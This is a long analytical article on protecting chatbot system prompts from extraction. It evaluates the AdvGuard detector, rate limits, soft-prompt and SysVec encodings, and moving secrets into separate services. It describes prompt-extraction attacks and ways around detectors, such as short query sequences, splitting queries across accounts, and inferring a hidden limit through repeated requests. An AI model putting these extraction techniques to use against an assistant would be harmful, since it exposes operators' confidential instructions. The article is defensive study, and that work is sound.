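| | PromptGuard 2 | LLM Guard | AdvGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito | 94.5–96.9% | 92.0–96.4% | 91.1–100% |
| Recall, PromptFuzz | 91.0–94.7% | 92.8–94.5% | 93.3–99.9% |
| Recall, LeakAgent | 34.9–35.5% | 71.3–72.4% | 94.1–99.5% |
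| Recall, PLeak | 56.7–57.4% | 77.3–78.5% | 94.4–98.7% |
| Ordinary queries flagged | 3.4–12.5% | 0.7–7.0% | 0–3.4% |

AdvGuard's advantage is largest on LeakAgent and PLeak, which find their queries by automated search. On Zhang and colleagues' requests, both older detectors caught slightly more than AdvGuard in two of the five sets, but with more false alarms. The researchers used the older detectors as released, without retraining them for prompt extraction, which probably explains part of the gap.

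AdvGuard also did well on attacks that its neural network had not seen. The researchers trained the network on three of the four attacks and tested it on the other, repeating this for each attack. On average, it recognised 99.98 percent of the unfamiliar attack groups, with no false alarms. This is good evidence that the network did not merely memorise particular attacks, although all four attacks produce large batches of related queries.

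AdvGuard's main F1 scores don't fit the stated mix of queries. With 1,000 attack queries, 9,000 ordinary ones and a false alarm rate of 3.4 percent, AdvGuard would flag 306 ordinary queries along with nearly all the attack queries, so about 77 percent of its alarms would be real. Its F1 score, which balances that percentage against recall, would be about 87, but the reported score for Zhang and colleagues' attack on the maths set is 98. A separate test on WildChat had the same false alarm rate and an F1 of 85.7, which does fit. The main F1 scores therefore seem to come from a mix with a much larger share of attacks, so recall and false alarm rates are safer to rely on.

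### Attacks that learn from the replies

The researchers also ran PLeak and LeakAgent against assistants protected by AdvGuard, so that both attacks could adjust their queries to the replies and refusals they received. The attacks recovered between 73 and 95 percent of prompts exactly without a defence, and between 0 and 1 percent with AdvGuard. With AdvGuard, up to 9 percent of reconstructions still contained the full prompt with extra text around it.

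PromptKeeper, the output filter, did about as well, with at most 3 percent containing the full prompt. AdvGuard has the advantage of needing no access to token probabilities or to the prompt, so an operator who rents a model can use it. It adds an average of 33 milliseconds to each query, which few customers would notice, and 99 percent of queries take less than a tenth of a second.

The targets were small open models, namely GPT-2 (from 2019), Falcon3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. AdvGuard checks only the queries, so its recall in the mixed test should not depend much on which model it protects. The leakage figures are harder to apply to a commercial assistant, because a more capable model might reveal more or less in response to a query that gets through.

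These attacks adapt to what the assistant returns, but they were not designed to evade AdvGuard, and nobody has yet tested it against attacks that were. Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks against their own image detector and found that these could weaken it but not defeat it completely.

### When most alarms are false

A shop assistant is likely to receive far fewer hostile queries than one in ten. If one query in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector has 99 percent recall and a 1 percent false alarm rate, a million queries include 100 hostile ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary queries, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

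Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about computer break-ins. In his example, a small office's computers produce a million log entries a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches all 20 can wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 harmless entries. He concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such detectors, because staff who see mostly false alarms soon ignore them all.

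AdvGuard raised no false alarms in several tests, but tests of this size can't establish a rate as low as Axelsson's. If a detector raises no false alarms in 10,000 ordinary queries, its true rate could plausibly be as high as three in 10,000. At that rate, if one query in 10,000 is hostile, only about a quarter of alarms would be real.

Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for detectors that compare images, lowering the false alarm rate also lowers the best achievable detection rate. AdvGuard has a similar trade-off. Raising its similarity threshold from the 80th percentile of ordinary queries to the 95th reduced recall from 99 to 81 percent.

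Ordinary users can also send very similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of consecutive stills from a security camera, which an image detector may wrongly flag as an attack. AdvGuard raised false alarms most often on maths problems and WildChat conversations. Many maths problems share the same phrasing, and people in a long conversation often return to one subject.

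The harm from a false alarm depends on how the service responds. WildChat conversations average about 12 turns. If each ordinary query independently had a 3.4 percent chance of a false alarm, 34 percent of 12-query conversations would contain at least one. Real false alarms probably cluster in fewer conversations, but after one, AdvGuard may refuse everything else the customer asks. An operator who expects mostly false alarms would do better with a milder response, such as answering the suspicious query without the confidential instructions.

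### Attacks too short or too ordinary to notice

AdvGuard can't use its graph until a group has 30 queries, and several attacks need fewer. Hui and colleagues used four queries per application on Poe, and JustAsk had 15 attempts at each production assistant. Against attacks this short, AdvGuard relies only on its ratings of individual queries.

That rating works well on blatant requests. On five collections that included many direct demands for the prompt, it caught 95 to 99.7 percent of attack queries. In the tests with longer conversations, it caught only 69 percent by itself. Lowering the minimum group size does not easily fix this, because small groups contain too little structure to classify. In one test, reducing the minimum from 30 queries to ten lowered recall from 98 to 62 percent. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions may escape early detection.

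The four attacks in the AdvGuard paper also leave out prompt inversion. Any curious customer might make output2prompt's four requests, and four queries are too few for graph-based detection. A detector that flagged these requests would also flag customers who make them innocently. AdvGuard doesn't examine the replies either, so it can't detect that they reveal a good deal about the prompt.

### One person, many sessions

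Nayan and colleagues assume that the service assigns every query to the right session, and they don't consider attackers who cooperate across accounts or sessions. They argue that dividing an attack among several identities would take more queries and make the answers harder to combine, but they don't test this. Clearing the graph also limits how far back AdvGuard can look, and they acknowledge that it may miss slow attacks as a result.

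Other research suggests that a detector could use a longer history if it had one. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) found that user-level detectors could recover signals spread over separate sessions, with F1 scores of 0.88 to 0.96. However, the study was about cyber misuse, and its data for ordinary users was synthetic.

Such a detector has to identify which sessions belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that a service cannot tell from requests alone whether accounts it is unable to link are pooling their answers. The auditor of the salary database had the same problem with colleagues who each asked for one total.

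### What linkage costs

A service can link queries more reliably by making new identities harder to obtain. Chen, Carlini and Wagner suggest tying each account to a credit card or phone number, or charging a fee. These measures hinder attackers, but they also exclude customers who lack a card or won't share a phone number. Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks narrow the gap in linkage but reduce access and privacy.

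Comparing queries over time mainly reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing suspicious. To compare this week's queries with last month's, the service has to keep last month's, along with something that identifies who sent them. Those queries may mention a customer's illness or the dates when their house will be empty. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and their detector stores a compressed representation of each image instead of the image. An operator could likewise store only the embeddings of text queries. This reduces the exposure but doesn't make the record anonymous, because embeddings are useful for detection only if they preserve much of a query's meaning. Clearing the graph every day, as AdvGuard can, protects customers better but also discards the evidence of a slow attack.

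A family that shares a tablet, or an office whose staff share a network address, may look like one user to a service that links queries. If the service merges their queries, harmless questions from different people can form a suspicious group. If it relies on accounts alone, one person with several accounts looks like several people, a weakness that *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* notes in account-based image detectors.

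Linking queries is easier to justify when the operator already collects the information needed to do it. A bank's assistant serves customers who have logged in, so linking their sessions requires little new information. Robin's shop serves anonymous visitors, and making them all register to protect 20 rules and a discount limit would probably cost the shop more in lost sales than a leaked prompt would.

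### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many queries an account or network address can send in a given time. The service doesn't have to judge what a query is for, so it can't mistake a maths problem for an attack. However, the limit inconveniences unusually active customers, and its effectiveness depends on how well the service can recognise the same user again.

A query limit is most useful against slow collection. In the earlier illustration, a 1,500-bit prompt that leaked one bit per reply took at least 1,484 queries to recover. With a limit of 50 queries a day, one account would need 30 days, and the developer might well revise the prompt in that time. Ten accounts could finish in three days, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get.

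The same limit would not stop output2prompt's four requests or a reply that quotes the entire prompt. A limit low enough to stop those would also keep an ordinary customer from asking about boots, tents, delivery and returns in one visit.

Combining limits with detection can make longer attacks more expensive. Hooda and colleagues cite a defence against copying image classifiers that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. If a similar defence for prompts required 65 accounts at a dollar each, the accounts would cost 65 dollars, whereas Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito spent less than a dollar to recover a prompt from GPT-4. The added cost might deter a curious user, but it would be too small to deter a competitor.

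## Isolating hidden instructions

Filters and detectors leave the system prompt in the model's context and try to stop it from leaking. An operator can also remove the prompt's text from the context. Prompt obfuscation, ProxyPrompt and SysVec replace the text with numbers that have much the same effect on the model, so it has no words to quote. OWASP recommends keeping secrets away from the model and handling them in ordinary software.

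Strict isolation means keeping confidential information where it cannot influence the text a user receives. Replacing words with numbers can't achieve that, because the numbers are useful only if they influence the replies.

### Searching for an unreadable substitute

A model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of numbers, the token's embedding, before processing it. Most possible lists of numbers don't correspond to any token. In *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024) look for a "soft prompt", a series of embeddings that makes the model answer as it would with the real system prompt but doesn't correspond to readable text.

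1. The operator collects sample questions and the model's answers to them under the real prompt.
2. A program starts with ten random tokens and has the model answer the same questions with those in place of the prompt.
3. It measures how far the words and their probabilities differ from the original answers, adjusts the embeddings slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats.
4. The service uses the finished embeddings in place of the prompt.

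The researchers also tried a version restricted to real tokens, which an operator could send to a rented model as ordinary text. This version hid the prompt badly. For example, the substitute for "Reply with a pirate accent" was mostly gibberish but included the words "Speak pirate tone". When they penalised readable text, the answers became less like the originals. They concluded that the substitute only works if it contains information about the desired behaviour.

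### How well prompt obfuscation works

Pape and colleagues tested soft prompts on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Most of the hidden prompts were very short, giving the model a task, such as answering questions, and one of seven styles, such as a pirate, a robot or the broadcaster David Attenborough. The program used 640 sample inputs for the search and 160 others for testing. The researchers also hid a real prompt from the GPT Store, for an anime girlfriend called Manga Miko.

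The table gives BLEU scores for how closely the answers matched those from the original prompt. The last column compares two batches of answers from the original prompt, since a model rarely words an answer the same way twice.

| Hidden prompt | No prompt | Soft prompt | Original prompt again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with a style | 18.1 | 40.3 | 37.1 |
| News summaries with a style | 13.8 | 46.6 | 42.4 |
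| Manga Miko | 28.1 | 40.4 | 36.3 |

The soft prompts kept the style and apparently matched the original better than it matched itself. The researchers suspect that soft prompts make a model more consistent. They also seem to have reported each soft prompt's best test-question score from the search, which would give the soft prompts an advantage over the original.

They measured leakage with the 105 requests from Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's attack. Depending on the style, an average of 2.5 to 18 requests across four datasets produced an exact copy of the ordinary text prompts, while none produced one of the soft prompts. When they lowered the threshold so that recovering half the prompt's tokens counted as a leak, one reply counted. It contained the word "poetic" but disclosed no instruction.

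These scores measure only recitation of the hidden instruction. In a published example, the protected model replies in thick pirate dialect that there are no earlier sentences to repeat. A reader could guess the hidden instruction from this reply, but it still counts as a success for the defence. The reply also quotes two dates that the chat template had added as normal text, so anything the operator leaves as normal text can still leak.

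Pape and colleagues also gave an attacker the model's weights and the soft prompt. Converting each embedding to the nearest real token produced nonsense. A more elaborate attack searched for readable text that would make the model give the same answers and found phrases such as "Write English in pirate accents". The researchers consider this attack very unrealistic because a user would not normally have the soft prompt. But the search was guided by the model's outputs, and every user sees at least their text.

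### ProxyPrompt and SysVec

ProxyPrompt (Zhuang, Nicolae, Wang and Fritz, 2025) also replaces the system prompt with optimised embeddings. According to *Just Ask*, the method adjusts these embeddings over 50 passes through a set of representative queries.

SysVec removes the system prompt from the model's input. *You Can't Steal Nothing* (2025), the paper that introduced it, argues that developers can't train a model to stop repeating its context, because the model needs that ability to summarise a document or pick out key sentences. Training it to refuse suspicious requests covers only the kinds the developers thought of. To demonstrate this, the researchers extracted prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 with a new attack. The teams behind Claude and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, confirmed the risk.

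A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. SysVec adds a fixed vector, or list of numbers, at one layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Here *h* is the layer's normal result, *v* is the vector that stands in for the prompt, and α sets its strength. The later layers continue from *h*′. For example, if *h* is (2, −1), *v* is (1, 3) and α is 0.5, then *h*′ is (2.5, 0.5).

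To find *v*, the researchers have the model answer each sample question twice, once with the text prompt and once without. They then adjust *v* to make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. For example, if a customer asks Robin, the camping shop's assistant, about boots, *v* should move the model from the generic advice it gives without the prompt toward Robin's cheerful answer, which mentions the returns policy.

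*You Can't Steal Nothing* reports that SysVec reduced leakage while preserving the model's general abilities. It also saves computation, because the model no longer processes a long prompt for every reply, and it helps the model keep following its instructions in long conversations. The researchers considered fine-tuning, which would build the prompt into the model's weights, but rejected it partly because of storage. Users created more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT in two months, and each would need its own weights. In Pape and colleagues' tests, even a compact form of fine-tuning took about 328 times as much storage as a soft prompt.

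### Why most operators can't use them

All three methods need the model's weights to calculate how to adjust the numbers. The service also has to accept embeddings as input or allow changes inside the model. *Just Ask* points out that the APIs of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic accept system prompts only as text. Robin's shop rents its model, so it would have to switch to an open one or wait for the provider to offer such a feature.

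*Just Ask* tested only two secrecy instructions, so a better one may exist. It therefore goes too far in calling the protection from the longer one the "practical upper bound" for what wording alone can achieve through an API. *PSM* describes a way to look for a better instruction, in which a language model writes protective text, tests it on the target and revises it, without access to the target's weights.

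### Why the replies still reveal the prompt

If changing Robin's discount limit from 15 to 20 percent makes any reply more or less likely, the replies carry information about the limit. This holds whether the limit is stored as a sentence, a soft prompt or a vector.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* describes prompt obfuscation and SysVec as replacing the prompt with something functionally equivalent that people can't read. For ordinary questions, functional equivalence means that

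*p*(reply | encoded prompt, question) ≈ *p*(reply | original prompt, question).

If the two sides were exactly equal, nobody could tell from ordinary answers which version had produced them, and output2prompt would infer the same prompt from both. An encoding that preserves the product more closely can therefore protect less against inversion.

Pape and colleagues' comparison with fine-tuning supports this argument, although they ran it for another purpose. They fine-tuned the model on its answers to the 640 sample inputs under the original prompt. For question answering with a style, the fine-tuned model scored 40.9 BLEU, against 40.3 for the soft prompt. The fine-tuning used only the inputs and answers, which a competitor with the same open model could collect as a customer. But this was an easy case, because the hidden style showed in nearly every answer.

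Pape and colleagues did not test inversion from many ordinary answers. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* defines a prompt leaking attack as one that gets the model to repeat its system prompt, which inversion doesn't do. ProxyPrompt's subtitle likewise describes it as a defence against extraction attacks. A direct test would be to run output2prompt on the same assistant twice, once with the text prompt and once with the encoded one.

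Encoding should work best on something like Robin's staff code word, "juniper". Ordinary answers don't reveal it, and without the text of the instruction, the model can't repeat it word for word. But the search uses only its sample questions, so if none of them includes "juniper", nothing makes the substitute preserve the staff mode, and the code word may stop working.

A rarely used rule could disappear in the same way. An exact number might also change, because a reply that accepts 16 percent shares nearly all its words with one that accepts 15 percent, so the BLEU score would barely change. Pape and colleagues' prompts were mostly about style, so their results don't show whether a soft prompt can preserve a precise limit.

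### Keeping secrets out of the context

OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The entry on system prompt leakage is now called "Hidden Context Exposure" and has moved from seventh place to eighth. According to the security company Invicti, the entry now covers any hidden information that the application gives the model. The ranking still depends mainly on a vote by practitioners, but for this edition OWASP also checked the vote against 6,639 classified incidents.

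According to SecureFlag, another security company, the new advice extends the earlier warning about credentials to all hidden context. Under this advice, developers should also keep descriptions of internal roles out of that context and should not rely on the model to enforce important controls.

The shop could follow this advice by moving Robin's discount limit to a pricing service, an ordinary program that the model can call. When a customer asks for 20 percent off, the model sends the item and the percentage to the service. The service compares the request with the limit and returns "accepted" or "rejected", and Robin politely passes on the answer. The number 15 never enters the model's context unless a programmer mistakenly has the service return it, as in "rejected, the maximum is 15".

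The main benefit is control over the price. A customer might get a model to ignore a sentence in its prompt, but the pricing service makes the same comparison whatever the customer says. Robin might still promise 20 percent by mistake, but the checkout would charge the price that the service allows.

The service does less to keep the limit secret. Suppose a customer knows only that it is a whole number from 0 to 63 and makes six requests:

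| Request | 32% | 16% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |

The limit must be 15. Moving it out of the model's context may even have made it easier to infer, because a model sometimes misapplies its instructions, whereas the service always applies the limit correctly. The limit still isn't isolated, because it determines what customers read.

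The shop could cap the number of attempts. With a cap of three, one customer could narrow the 64 possible limits only to eight, but a second customer who knew those results could find the limit with three more requests. Logging requests doesn't prevent this, though it can show the shop that many customers have started asking for exactly 15 percent. The simplest solution is to choose a limit the shop can afford to give everyone, so that it would lose little if the number appeared on a discount forum.

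An access key is different because no reply depends on which valid key the service uses. Suppose the shop replaces the key that the service needs to check the stock database. The next morning, the service still reports 12 pairs of boots. No number of replies can reveal the key, as long as it never appears in a result or an error message. Persuasion can't make a model disclose a code it never received, and the secret codes that Serpa and colleagues' agent obtained were all in system prompts.

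Hiding the key doesn't limit what people can do with it, though. If the service returns purchase prices whenever Robin requests them, a customer only has to get Robin to request them. The service needs to check who is using Robin. The shop could have its staff log in, and the service would return purchase prices only to staff accounts. The shop could then delete the line about "juniper", since the code word would no longer give access to anything.

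### Whether prompts should be secret at all

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito found that neither output filters nor secrecy instructions reliably protect prompts, and they conclude that "prompts are not secrets". Simon Willison and the output2prompt researchers also hold that developers should not treat prompts as secrets. Serpa and colleagues cite a study of 14,904 custom GPTs that found 92.2 percent vulnerable to prompt extraction. Security that depends on keeping a prompt hidden is therefore likely to fail.

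Others argue that prompts are worth protecting even if the protection is imperfect. *PSM* points out that people buy and sell good prompts in online marketplaces, so a leak can cost the owner money. *You Can’t Steal Nothing* describes prompts as perhaps the most valuable assets of the applications that use them. Both papers propose defences, so they benefit if the problem is serious. But OpenEvidence valued its prompt enough to sue a competitor over it.

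A leak after six months arguably does less damage than one in the first week, and an incomplete copy is less useful to a competitor. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito expect that an attacker with "sufficient resources" could get past a detector, but stopping attackers without those resources may be enough for a small company.

The two sides often have different parts of the prompt in mind. The commercial argument works for content that loses value gradually as the copy gets worse, such as a persona, a set of examples or a long list of rules. A competitor with half of Robin's rules has a worse assistant than the shop does. Delaying competitors also helps, because the shop can keep improving the rules while others try to copy them.

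That argument fails for credentials and permissions. A password is compromised after one leak, and whoever obtains it doesn't need the other 20 sentences. Delaying the leak doesn't help much either, since the operator may not notice it and so may not change the password. Ordinary software can hold this information without making the assistant any worse, so there is little reason to put it in a prompt.

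The commercial argument is a weak reason to keep the discount limit secret. The limit is so short that even an incomplete copy of the prompt could reveal it, and customers can find it by haggling.

Secrecy is harder to defend when instructions work against the person using the assistant. Meta left the instructions for WhatsApp's support chatbot in its help pages, and people learned from them that the chatbot had been told not to mention privacy laws. If Meta had stored those instructions as a vector, anyone who found it would have seen only numbers. Pape and colleagues acknowledge that their method could help conceal fraud or manipulation, and they urge developers who use it to disclose that to auditors when appropriate.
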